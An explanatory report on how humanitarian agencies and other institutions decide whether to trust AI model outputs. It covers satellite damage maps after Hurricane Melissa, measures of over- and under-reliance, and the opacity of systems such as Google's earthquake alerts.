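# How institutions decide when to trust AI model outputs, and what transparency contributes

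## Where do AI outputs enter the decisions of humanitarian agencies and other institutions?

Institutions that respond to disasters, distribute aid, protect children, treat patients or set bail increasingly base part of their decisions on the output of an AI model. A model is a computer program that has learned patterns from past data and applies them to new cases. Its output may be a map of damaged buildings, a flood warning, a forecast of hunger, a score for one person's risk or a summary of a long document. The person who acts on the output usually had no part in building the model and often cannot check the result before the decision is due. This difficulty is clear in humanitarian work, meaning emergency help for people caught in disasters and wars, because one output may pass through several organisations before anybody spends money based on it.

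### One damage map, from satellite to donor

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 as a Category 5 storm and left debris on many roads in the west of the island. Satellite images offered a quick way to find out which buildings had collapsed. Space agencies share such images after disasters under a voluntary agreement, and UN-SPIDER's *International Charter Space and Major Disasters* lists the UN Satellite Centre (UNOSAT) among the bodies that may activate it for UN agencies. International Charter Space and Major Disasters' *Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica* records that the agreement was activated for Melissa. Getting a usable pair of images, one from before the disaster and one from after, takes from less than a day to several days, and thick cloud can spoil them.

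UNOSAT's analysts used to mark all the damage by hand. Since late 2025 they have also had a geospatial model, which produces information tied to places, often from satellite images or weather data. Bromley, Jauer and Matias describe the system in *AI from Google Research and UN boosts humanitarian disaster response*. One component outlines every building. Another scans the post-disaster image and shades the areas where damage looks heaviest, to show analysts where to look first. The analysts then compare images from before and after the disaster for a sample of buildings and label each building by its damage. Another model learns from those labels and classifies the remaining buildings. It works best with at least 500 examples of each class, which some disaster areas do not supply. Finally, an analyst reviews the result, corrects it where necessary and publishes it.

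UN Global Pulse, the UN innovation lab that leads the project, reports that the system gave preliminary damage scores to more than 385,000 buildings across 3,776 square kilometres in Jamaica. The analyst sees the images, the outlines, the labels and the model's classification of each building, which is more than anyone later in the process sees. But because the system is meant to avoid inspecting every building individually, the analyst has to trust that the labelled sample resembles the rest. The model also detects mainly severe damage and destruction, so a house with lighter damage may look untouched on the map.

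A coordinator sees the finished map next to figures from many other bodies. In its situation report of 3 November, OCHA (2025), the UN office that coordinates relief between agencies, listed headline numbers with a source under each, including 1.6 million people affected (Pan American Health Organization) and 359,000 in need of food assistance (World Food Programme). A reader at this stage has to rely on the agency's reputation instead of the images.

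To send out crews and trucks, a head of operations needs to know how much work the damage creates. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) estimated this in tonnes of debris. Its *More than 4.8 million tonnes of debris left by Hurricane Melissa* (2025) divides the total into 2.1 million tonnes from buildings, 1.3 million of vegetation and 1.4 million of personal property. Anyone who plans with those figures relies on the damage map and on assumptions about how much rubble a ruined building leaves. UNDP called the figures minimum estimates and expected them to rise as field assessments came in. Jamaica's government meanwhile carried out its own housing damage assessment. Prime Minister Andrew Holness said its findings were guiding relief while teams verified them in priority communities, the Jamaica Observer (2025) reported.

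Donors are furthest from the images and receive mostly totals and prose. By 3 November the UN's emergency fund had allocated $4 million to Jamaica, though a damage map can have been only one factor in that decision. UNDP's debris release included an appeal for more donor money. In *After the Storm*, Jackson (2025) wrote for UNDP that an assessment of 960,000 buildings had found nearly 200,000 damaged or destroyed, and that numbers like these provide "the blueprint for Jamaica's recovery". People closer to the images use more cautious language. UNOSAT warned that the analysis in its map of the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar was preliminary and had not yet been validated in the field. GFDRR, a disaster-risk facility at the World Bank, described its remote estimate for Jamaica as a first-order figure and no substitute for detailed work on the ground.

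### The basic terms

Trust is a person's or institution's willingness to depend on a model when a mistake would have serious consequences. Reliance is what people do with an output, whether they follow it, change it or reject it. Trust and reliance can differ. For example, a head of operations who distrusts a damage map may still use it to route trucks because no other map will arrive that week. Determining whether either one matches the model's actual reliability requires measurement.

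Transparency means making information about a model's data, workings, performance and limits available to those who need it. A model can be opaque because someone withholds this information or because the model is too complex to follow, and these causes need different remedies. Google and its partners published the damage classifier's code, which deals with the first cause but does little to make the model easier to follow.

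An explanation, which is narrower than transparency, is an account of why a model gave one particular output, for example because the outline of a roof changed between two images. Auditability means there are enough records (image dates, labels, corrections) for someone else to check how a model was built, tested and used. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to justify a decision to others who can judge it and impose consequences. An institution can keep excellent records of a model even if nobody there has to answer for the decision.

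### The main kinds of output

Some damage maps are checked more thoroughly than others, as two that UNDP published in June 2026 show. For Beirut and Mount Lebanon, UNDP's *Building-Level Damage Assessment* (2026) combined the model's output with records from the UN's security department and the Lebanese army, and a field exercise with Lebanon's national research council then verified the results. For South Lebanon, UNDP's *Building-Level Damage Assessment* (2026) relied on visual checks from the office, with no comparison on the ground, as UNDP openly stated. UNDP's *Rapid damage assessment estimates over USD 1.38 Billion in building damage* (2026) used the South Lebanon map to produce its dollar estimate and counted 11,095 buildings as completely destroyed. Readers who see only the dollar figure cannot tell how the underlying map was checked.

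Humanitarian agencies can use hazard forecasts to release money before a disaster happens. In this approach, called anticipatory action, agencies agree in advance on a threshold, or trigger, and send aid when a forecast crosses it. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (Ali, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that OCHA secured $5.2 million two weeks before the peak of the 2020 monsoon floods in Bangladesh and reached over 220,000 people before the flooding. The cost per person was about half that of the 2019 response. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, uses flood predictions from a partnership with Google Research. *Harnessing AI for Humanitarian Impact* (Mandefro, 2026) puts their accuracy at 83%, although this figure does not separate false alarms from missed floods. People exercise most of their judgement when they set the trigger, so they have to decide how far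 to trust a forecast well before they see it.

Food-crisis and displacement forecasts cover longer periods and mostly inform plans and budgets. The World Food Programme monitors food security with its HungerMap, the UN refugee agency built Project Jetson to predict displacement in Somalia, and Catholic Relief Services forecasts food prices. Agencies are also looking at mobile phone data that could flag mass displacement, according to Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026). Data is often the weak point, and Mandefro notes that the Danish Refugee Council lacked enough historical data for robust displacement models. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *The State of Open Humanitarian Data 2026* (2026) estimates that 68% of crisis data across 22 operations was available and up to date, down from 74% a year earlier.

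A risk score estimates the chance of an outcome for one person or family, such as a defendant being arrested again, a child coming to harm or a patient deteriorating. Courts, child-welfare offices and hospitals have more experience with these scores than aid agencies have. The nearest humanitarian equivalent is an algorithm that helps to choose who receives aid. Ali and colleagues see a strong tension in this use between speed and fair treatment of different groups. A wrong score harms a particular person, who may never learn that the score existed.

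Text summaries and drafts from language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are the most ordinary kind of output. The Norwegian Refugee Council has a chatbot that retrieves internal documents, and Mercy Corps reports efficiency gains of 40 to 60% in synthesising documents. An officer who reads a two-page summary instead of forty field reports has to open the reports to see what the model left out. One technology leader told Ali and colleagues that it was hard to justify such outputs to stakeholders without knowing how the system had produced them.

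### What sets institutional decisions apart

In an institution, the people who accept an AI output, act on it and suffer from its mistakes are generally different people. Mandefro treats the scepticism of frontline staff and affected communities as a legitimate safeguard, as well as an obstacle to adoption, because they bear the consequences of model errors. Errors can also disrupt the agencies themselves. Ali and colleagues cite a 2018 audit of refugee registration in Uganda, where failures in biometric and digital identity systems inflated the population figures. Donors suspended funding, and aid organisations had to stop operations and rethink how they distributed help. The system was a registry rather than a predictive model, but a wrong damage total from a model could do the same kind of harm.

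Emergencies also leave little time for decisions. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025), a review of 51 studies, describes a set of experiments that varied how long people had to consider an AI prediction. When the prediction was wrong, participants disagreed with it 48% of the time if they had 10 seconds, and 67% of the time if they had 25. These percentages do not carry over to an emergency, where a head of operations has hours rather than seconds, but they suggest that people are more likely to accept an error when they are rushed.

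Ali and colleagues describe aid organisations as having to answer for their decisions "upward" to donors and governments and "downward" to the communities they serve. One of the study's interviewees declined to use AI-supported decisions when the model's outputs came without an explanation. Mandefro found no shared framework for dividing responsibility for harm among the developer, the organisation that uses the model and the funder.

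### How widespread use is

The broadest figures come from two surveys by the Humanitarian Leadership Academy, which trains aid workers, and Data Friendly Space, a nonprofit that builds data tools. *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025?* (2025) covers 144 countries and territories. The follow-up, *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026), covers more than 120 countries.

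| | May–June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 2,539 | 1,729 |
| Have used AI tools for work | 93% | 95.3% |
| Use them daily or weekly | 70% | 75.0% |
| Say AI is widely integrated in their organisation | 8% | 9.0% |
| Report a formal AI policy | 22% | 23.3% |
| Say AI has improved efficiency | 47% | 64.6% |
| Say AI has led to better decisions | 38% | 54.0% |

Neither the 93% nor the small rise after it can represent humanitarian workers in general, because the respondents were self-selected. The organisers shared the 2025 survey through their own networks, newsletters and social media, and anyone who felt connected to the sector could answer. They acknowledge that this probably drew people with better digital skills and a more favourable view of technology than the wider workforce. They also disclose that Data Friendly Space owns an AI platform. The Humanitarian Leadership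 Academy's *75% of humanitarians now use AI regularly* (2026), the release for the second survey, reports that people who answered both times use AI daily at a markedly higher rate. Madigan Johnson of Data Friendly Space took this as a sign of what sustained commitment makes possible, but one would expect the same result if enthusiasts are the most likely to fill in a second questionnaire about AI.

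The policy figure is probably more reliable, because a sample of keen users should, if anything, overstate how many organisations have a policy. Only 21% of the 317 senior leaders in the 2025 sample reported one, so the low figure can't be explained by junior staff being unaware of their organisation's policy. In 2026, the share of respondents reporting a policy ranged from 13% in local organisations to 39% in UN agencies.

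Respondents mostly took AI to mean ChatGPT, Copilot and similar tools for writing, research and translation. Fewer than 10% used AI for technical work such as coding, machine learning, forecasting or satellite imagery. The surveys therefore provide little evidence about the outputs that affect where agencies send trucks and money. A few specialists produce those outputs, and a relief officer who plans from a UNOSAT map may not think of it as using AI. Ali and colleagues found a similar division in 15 interviews with technology leaders. AI was common in office work and analysis, while mission-critical uses remained pilots under close human oversight. Only three of the 15 worked in humanitarian organisations.

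### The case for wider use, and the sceptics

The International Rescue Committee (IRC), a large aid organisation, has publicly argued for wider use of AI. *How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis* reports that the organisation uses AI in 20 projects. In *I’m a humanitarian leader who’s all in on AI. Here’s why*, its research chief, Annan (2026), points out that almost 260 million people need help and that aid has shrunk by 25% since 2024. Annan expects that satellite imagery could help vaccination teams find 10 to 20% more children and cut the cost per child by a quarter. The vaccination figures are projections, and pilots in Somalia had not yet started at the time of writing.

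Annan's stronger evidence comes from a test with disappointing results. The organisation tested an assistant for its information service over six months in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya, while staff scored the answers for safety and for sensitivity to clients and to trauma. The pass rate rose from 52% to 77%, and staff reported working about 70% faster. Because roughly one answer in four still failed, the organisation had a person review every response and kept the most sensitive questions away from the model.

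Mandefro's synthesis for NetHope, a technology consortium of nonprofits, covers 11 projects, including the GiveDirectly and Danish Refugee Council forecasts. All 11 kept humans in the loop. However, the evidence is self-reported, and Mandefro acknowledges that organisations tend to choose tractable problems for AI, which may make AI look more effective than it is.

Kapila (2026), in *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?*, argues that AI can make aid delivery more efficient but that nobody can code it to make moral choices. This objection applies more strongly to a system that ranks households for food than to one that counts collapsed roofs, though a roof count may in practice decide which district gets help first. *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* calls AI "the technology of humanitarian austerity", arguing that agencies adopt it because they must do more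 with less. In the 2025 survey, nearly everyone used AI but only 38% thought it had improved decisions, which fits that description. The 2026 figure, 54%, fits it less well. Both figures measure whether users believe AI improved decisions, rather than how those decisions turned out.

Annan's case depends on a human reading every answer before it goes out. That reviewer costs money too, and the shortage that makes the assistant attractive also makes it tempting to cut the reviewer.

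## How can one tell whether trust in a model is calibrated?

Paying someone to check a model's output is worthwhile only if they catch its errors. To find out whether they do, an institution has to compare what people did with each output against what turned out to be true. Asking people how much they trust the model, or counting how often they agree with it, is easier but doesn't show whether they catch its errors.

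In the 1980s, as computer-based decision aids spread, researchers began studying whether people trusted them appropriately. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes early studies in which people followed advice that was plainly wrong, and accidents in which operators disregarded correct information from control systems. By the 1990s researchers were using the term "trust calibration" for the match between people's trust and a system's reliability. This is separate from a model's own calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur.

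### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Much later work builds on *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal. Its examples of failure include both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

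Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's level of trust and what the system can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes with the system's performance. A coordinator who places almost the same trust in a damage map that is 60% accurate as in one that is 95% accurate has poor resolution. Specificity is how much trust depends on the particular function of the system (functional specificity) or on the current situation (temporal specificity). The damage classifier in Jamaica detects mainly severe damage, so a planner with good functional specificity would trust its count of collapsed buildings more than its count of intact ones. With good temporal specificity, the planner would also trust the classifier less when cloud covered part of the image.

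Trust that lacks resolution and specificity can match a model's average accuracy while being too high or too low in every case. Suppose a flood model makes equal numbers of forecasts for large and small rivers, and is right 95% of the time on the large ones and 65% on the small ones, so its overall accuracy is 80%. An office that trusts every forecast as if it were 80% reliable trusts the model too little on large rivers and too much on small ones.

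People can also trust a model the right amount for a bad reason. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) calls trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted when something else does. A coordinator who trusts a damage map because its layout looks professional may happen to trust it the right amount, but would trust it just as much if the model got worse. One test is therefore to lower the model's quality and see whether trust falls.

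Jacovi and colleagues also argue that trust always concerns a particular "contract", a specific behaviour the user expects, such as accuracy, privacy or equal treatment of different groups. An agency may have good reason to trust a model to find collapsed buildings but no reason to trust its operator with the locations of people sheltering nearby. Even trust in accuracy need not depend on the overall score. If a model choosing between two answers is right half the time, it does no better than chance overall, but users who can tell which cases it handles well have good reason to trust it on those.

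### Why questionnaires and agreement rates fall short

A questionnaire about trust measures an attitude, which may not match how much people rely on a system in practice. According to Lee and See, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and people act on their intentions only as far as time, workload and other constraints allow. For example, an operator may trust an automated system but have no time to switch it on.

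Studies that measured both trust and reliance found a loose connection between them. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the correlations between people's trust in automation and their dependence on it, and found that the average was quite low. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), the correlation was moderate, at 0.425, which means that stated trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how much participants followed the AI's advice. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) relied heavily on AI even though they doubted its competence, citing invented facts and weak mathematics. They showed the reverse pattern with human experts. The study used interviews and think-aloud sessions, so it cannot show how common the pattern is.

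Information about a system may also change what people think of it without changing how they use it. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which such information helped people judge an expert system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. If an agency published a model's error rates and then surveyed its staff, it could conclude that publishing them had worked even though the staff were making the same decisions as before.

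Counting how often people agree with a model avoids the weaknesses of self-report, but people who agree may have reached the same answer alone. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analysed four studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis and then gave a final answer. Final answers matched the AI's in 71% of cases for twelve radiologists reading knee scans, and in 72% for seven orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures. But the radiologists had changed their answers in only 6% of cases, and overall their final answers were no closer to the AI's than their first ones. The orthopaedists had changed theirs in 24%. The spinal study used only 12 X-ray images, so its figures are imprecise, but the two groups had clearly used the AI differently despite agreeing with it at nearly the same rate.

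People can also agree with a model when it is wrong. In the heart-trace study, when clinicians agreed with the AI, both were wrong 27% of the time. Agreement does not show trust either, since a person who distrusts a model may check every output and find that most are right.

### A worked example

Suppose a model labels 100 buildings as damaged or undamaged and is right about 80 of them. Two teams review the labels and make the final decisions. Team A follows 75 of the 80 correct labels and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Team B follows 72 of the correct labels and 8 of the wrong ones.

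| Measure | How to calculate it | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Labels followed ÷ all labels | 90/100 = 90% | 80/100 = 80% |
| Over-reliance | Wrong labels followed ÷ all wrong labels | 15/20 = 75% | 8/20 = 40% |
| Under-reliance | Right labels rejected ÷ all right labels | 5/80 = 6.25% | 8/80 = 10% |
| Final accuracy | Correct final calls ÷ all calls | 80/100 = 80% | 84/100 = 84% |

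Team A agrees with the model more often than Team B and rejects fewer of its right labels, but Team A's map has 20 errors and Team B's has 16. Because there are only two possible labels, rejecting a wrong one always gives the right one. A team's final accuracy is therefore the model's accuracy, plus the wrong labels the team rejected, minus the right labels it rejected. That is 80 + 5 − 5 = 80 for Team A and 80 + 12 − 8 = 84 for Team B. Without Team A's review, the agency would have published the same number of errors, though some of them would have been on different buildings.

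Team B relies on the labels better than Team A because its choice to follow or reject a label depends more on whether the label is right. Team B followed 90% of the right labels and 40% of the wrong ones, a gap of 50 percentage points. Team A followed 93.75% of the right labels and 75% of the wrong ones, a gap of 18.75 points. If Team B had followed a random 80% of the labels, its final accuracy would have been about 68%.

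This ranking treats every error as equally harmful. If rejecting a correct label did more than about 2.3 times as much harm as following a wrong one, Team A would rank higher. The harm also depends on the label, because overlooking a collapsed house is usually worse than sending a crew to an intact one.

Another common measure is the switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which people change to the model's answer. Calculating it for these teams requires knowing what they thought before they saw the labels.

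### Three views of appropriate reliance

Researchers disagree about whether to take account of that first answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, of which ten took what they call the Traditional view, ten the Appropriateness view and two the Dominance view. To compare the three views, suppose Team B had labelled every building itself before seeing the model's labels, and had got 74 right. The table sorts the team's 100 decisions by whether its first answer, the model's label and its final answer were each right.

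| First answer | Model | Final answer | Team B | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
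| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 12 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

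Researchers who take the Traditional view ask only whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. They would find eight cases of over-reliance here.

Schemmer and colleagues, who introduced the Appropriateness view in 2023, would find two. They count only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first, and in the other six the team had already made the model's mistake by itself. Their first rate, relative AI reliance, is the share of the team's own mistakes that it corrected when the model was right, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Their second, relative self-reliance, is the share of the team's own right answers that it kept when the model was wrong, here 12 of 14, or 86%. Excluding cases of initial agreement means that more data is needed to estimate both rates precisely. The team's switch rate is 14 of 34, or 41%, and two of those 14 switches were for the worse.

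*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) notes that the Appropriateness view also requires the people and the model together to do better than either would alone. Team B meets this condition, with 84% against 74% for its own first answers and 80% for the model. Team A cannot meet it because it only equals the model.

Cabitza and colleagues proposed the Dominance view in 2023. They use odds ratios instead of shares to measure whether the technology's influence on the final decision was beneficial or detrimental. Their terms clash with ordinary usage, since Team B showed "beneficial over-reliance" when it gave up a wrong answer for the model's right one, although on either of the other views it did what it should.

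Researchers don't all use the same formula for over-reliance. In the appendix to their review, Raees and Papangelis define it as the number of right first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the AI, divided by all initial disagreements. Team B's over-reliance is then 2 of 34, or about 6%, instead of 40%. They use the same denominator for under-reliance, which raises Team B's rate from 10% to 24%. Published rates are comparable only if the researchers used the same formula.

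A single combined score also has problems. Campagner and colleagues built one that gives credit for a shared right answer only if the person became more confident after seeing the AI's advice. The knee radiologists scored just 0.28 out of 1. This may be partly because an expert who is already certain cannot become more confident and so earns no credit for being right.

For a relief agency, the Traditional count is the better guide to harm, because the six shared errors misdirect crews just as the other two do. First answers help the agency decide what to fix. Warning staff about automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, might prevent the two errors that Team B adopted from the model. Preventing the shared errors would take clearer images or better training.

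### What institutions find hard to measure

Most of these measures come from settings unlike a relief operation. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or paid online workers, and about a third simulated the AI. A second review from the same group, *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice* (2026), argues that such research largely overlooks realistic decisions. The experimenter also knows the right answer to every question, whereas an institution may learn it months later, for only a few cases, or never. For example, without a comparison on the ground, nobody can say how often the people who used UNDP's South Lebanon map were right to follow it.

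Partial checks can mislead as well. If assessors visit only the buildings that a map marks as damaged, they can count its false alarms but will never find the damage it missed. A random sample of all buildings would solve this, but it would require many visits to intact houses.

People also need to learn the correct answers to adjust their reliance. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant instructed to argue for right or wrong answers. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow a consistently accurate assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%, a difference that Jones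 and colleagues do not treat as a real advantage for either. Five short conversations about puzzles are weak evidence about how people would rely on a flood model over months of work. Still, a forecasting office that never learns how its forecasts turned out is in much the same position as the participants without feedback.

Acting on a forecast can also make it harder to tell whether the forecast was right. If a model predicts hunger in a district, agencies send food and no hunger follows, the forecast may have been wrong or the food may have worked. An evaluator who records a false alarm may understate the model's accuracy and fault staff for over-reliance when their decision saved lives. Child-welfare scores have the same problem because a social worker's visit may prevent the predicted harm. Flood forecasts are easier to check because sending cash to households does not change the river's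 height, which a gauge can still measure.

The metrics require one first answer, one piece of advice and one final answer, but several people may shape an aid decision in turn, so one must also decide whose reliance to measure. Raees and Papangelis include an experiment by Chiang and colleagues (2023) that compared groups with individuals in judging whether defendants would reoffend, but a group discussing one case together is still simpler than a decision that passes through several offices.

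People often give no first answer of their own before they see a model's output. UNOSAT's analysts, for example, see the model's shading before they label any building. An agency could collect independent first answers by having analysts label a random sample of buildings before they see any output. This would not be enough for written summaries, because researchers have developed most reliance metrics for outputs that are simply right or wrong, and a summary can be accurate in every sentence but omit the main point.

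### Trust in the model, its maker and the colleague who passes it on

When a coordinator calls a map trustworthy, it is often unclear what they trust. *Trust in foundation models and GenAI* (McKenzie, Janowicz and Kessler, 2025), which covers geographic uses of foundation models, separates trust in the training data, in the model and in the people who built it. Foundation models are large models that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

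Trust in the data can be misplaced even when the data are physical measurements. For example, observers record wildlife mostly in certain regions and near transport routes, and worldwide directories of place names are more complete for Western countries. Researchers may also estimate values between the points they sampled, as with soil measurements, and feed the estimates into a model without including their uncertainty. Trusting the model means trusting both that the technology runs reliably and that the patterns it learned make sense in a new place. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a model trained only on American social data, which would probably recommend privacy rules that do not fit German norms. Trust in the makers matters because they choose the model's data, size and training objective.

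An agency can be right to trust a model's developer but wrong to trust the damage map the model produces. For example, a competent and honest developer may build a damage model from images of concrete city blocks, and the model may then fail on timber houses.

McKenzie and colleagues propose these categories but don't measure them, and they have in mind an end user who relies on the model's output. Many people in an institution receive that output from a colleague. Lee and See point out that reputation and gossip shape trust in people one has never met, and that the public trusts engineers because of the profession's education and regulation. They also cite research in which trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while trust in the organisation depended on how supportive and fair it seemed. A coordinator can't learn from any of these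 qualities how often a model mistakes a shadow for a collapsed roof.

People don't always rely on the adviser they trust more. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, participants screened X-ray images with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and what they believed was another person. They often disregarded both. Later in the task, their relative trust in the two advisers had no significant relationship with which one they relied on.

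An agency could separate trust in a map from trust in its sender by showing staff the same map under different senders' names, and then maps of different quality under the same name. If their reliance changes with the name but not with the quality, they are trusting the sender. That can be reasonable if the sender has done some checking, such as comparing images from before and after a storm, but merely forwarding the file gives staff no reason to trust the map.

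## Why do decision makers turn down models they cannot inspect?

A coordinator who receives a damage map from a colleague may want to examine the model that produced it, but usually cannot. Some officials therefore decline to use such models at all. Susan Wolfinbarger, who formerly worked on conflict at the US State Department, described this reluctance at a panel discussion reported by ADF Magazine. Government officials often prefer to talk policy through with people they know, and she thought moving from a call to a friend to "a big black box" was asking a lot of them.

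### Secrecy, complexity and missing documentation

A model may be a black box because its developer keeps its details secret. One example is Google's AlphaEarth, a foundation model pretrained on Earth-observation data. Google offers the model's outputs through its mapping platform, but the model's design, training code and training data remain proprietary (Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues, 2026, *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*). Only Google can change that, by publishing more or by giving outside examiners access.

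A complex model is still hard to understand when its developer publishes everything about it. *Survey of Multimodal Geospatial Foundation Models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a common training method in which the developer hides parts of satellite images and the model learns to fill them in. The trained model can then turn any place into an embedding, a long list of numbers that captures patterns in the images. Users feed the embeddings into a smaller model that makes the map they want. Nobody decided what each number in an embedding should stand for, so users can't find out by reading the code. One researcher in a survey by Young and colleagues had generated embeddings without trouble but still had to work out what they meant.

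Sometimes a system is opaque only because nobody has written down how it works or where its data came from. In the World Bank's *Geospatial Practices and Obstacles in Humanitarian and Development Projects*, an interview study, users of shared humanitarian data were unsure whether the data were current, authoritative or quality controlled. Models have similar gaps. Young and colleagues found that about 70% of the geospatial models they could assess had a README file as their main documentation, written for readers with the same technical background as the developers. This kind of opacity is the easiest to fix, since it takes only the developer's time.

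A model's opacity also depends on who is inspecting it. In an influential 2016 account, the sociologist Jenna Burrell listed the inability to read code as a source of opacity, separate from deliberate concealment and from the mismatch between machine learning and human reasoning. A relief officer who can't read code may learn nothing from a published repository that an engineer would find informative.

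### Errors that outsiders cannot locate

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts system uses the motion sensors in phones to detect shaking, estimates the earthquake's magnitude and warns people the shaking has not yet reached. It sends a "Be Aware" message for light shaking and also has a "Take Action" alert, which sounds a loud alarm even on a phone set to Do Not Disturb.

At 04:17 on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-east Türkiye. It and another large earthquake later that day killed more than 55,000 people. According to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*, its reporters spent months looking for anyone who had received a Take Action alert before the first earthquake and found no one. Google told the BBC in 2023 that its alert system had "performed well".

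Outsiders could therefore tell that something had probably gone wrong, but not what. Writing in the earth-science magazine Eos (2024), Kuglitsch, Pelivan and colleagues listed three stages at which the system might have failed: training the model, detecting the earthquake and triggering the alert. Google had not released the information needed to tell which stage was responsible. Kuglitsch and colleagues considered ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's warning system, far more transparent, and a public body is accountable for its alerts.

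Google's researchers published their account, *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues), in 2025. According to the BBC's report on the paper, the system had estimated the first earthquake's magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. Its actual magnitude was 7.8, which releases over 20,000 times as much energy as a 4.9. The system sent 469 Take Action alerts, although ten million people were close enough to need one and could have had up to 35 seconds' warning. Elizabeth Reddy of the Colorado School of Mines objected that this information had taken more than two years to come out. During that time, anyone deciding whether to rely on the system had no way of knowing that it could badly underestimate a large earthquake.

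Google changed the algorithm and simulated the first earthquake again, and this time the system generated ten million Take Action alerts. This is only weak evidence of how the system would perform in the next large earthquake, because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong in this one.

The other figures that Google has released also leave out missed warnings. Stogaitis and colleagues report that 85% of people who received an alert felt shaking, which suggests few false alarms. But that figure excludes people who should have received an alert and did not, which was the failure in Türkiye. The same limitation applies to the 11.4 million people Google counts as warned before a 2026 earthquake in Venezuela (Nield, 2026, *Got an Android phone?*) and to the billion alerts since 2021 (Kerns, 2026, *Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter*).

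Google's earthquake warning system has spread despite its opacity. Kerns reports that it now covers more than 200 countries and regions, up from 98. Phone owners can receive its alerts even if their government has not assessed it. Opacity can lead to too much trust as well as too little. Harold Tobin, who directs a seismic network in the north-western United States, worried that some governments might neglect their own warning systems because Google already had one.

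### Decisions that nobody can defend

An official who acts on a model's output may later have to justify the decision to a minister, an auditor or a donor. *The Vital Next Step for Decision-Grade Geo-AI* (2026), a briefing from the British climate-data network Space4Climate, argues that institutions now ask "Can we stand behind it?" about satellite-based AI, rather than whether it is innovative. The briefing came out of an industry panel and promotes the UK's satellite sector, so it is better evidence of what suppliers hear from customers than of why customers turn models down.

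Ali and colleagues heard similar concerns about defensibility from technology leaders in mission-driven organisations. One leader had declined AI-supported decisions that came without an explanation. *AI Adoption in NGOs* (2025), a literature review, finds charities particularly vulnerable to reputational damage because they face pressure to stay transparent and keep the public's trust.

These pressures can make it reasonable for an official to reject a model that is more accurate than the current method. Suppose an established flood model misses 15 floods in 100 and a new, opaque one misses 10. Switching would protect more people but leave the official more exposed to blame. If the new model missed a flood, the official would have to defend a method they cannot describe, whereas with the established model they could point out that everyone uses it.

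Showing officials a model's inner workings may not persuade them to use it. A minister is more likely to ask who tested the model, where and with what result than to ask how it weighs its inputs. Officials could get those answers from an audit, even if the model were too complex to follow.

Decision makers can also reject an output because of national politics. Young and colleagues surveyed 11 conservation researchers, one of whom worked mainly with finished products and tried to get them used in policy. This researcher worried most that countries would reject AI products "even if they are obviously better than things they are using". Another respondent's main obstacle was the lack of reliable global data that national experts accept. A government may distrust a map of its own territory because foreigners made it, even if they documented it well.

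### Patterns without a known cause

Someone who understands the process behind a forecast can often tell when the forecast will stop working. A hydrologist who uses a physical model of a river knows that a new dam upstream will change the flow and that the model needs updating. A model that has learned to associate patterns in satellite images with later flooding may give no sign that the association no longer holds.

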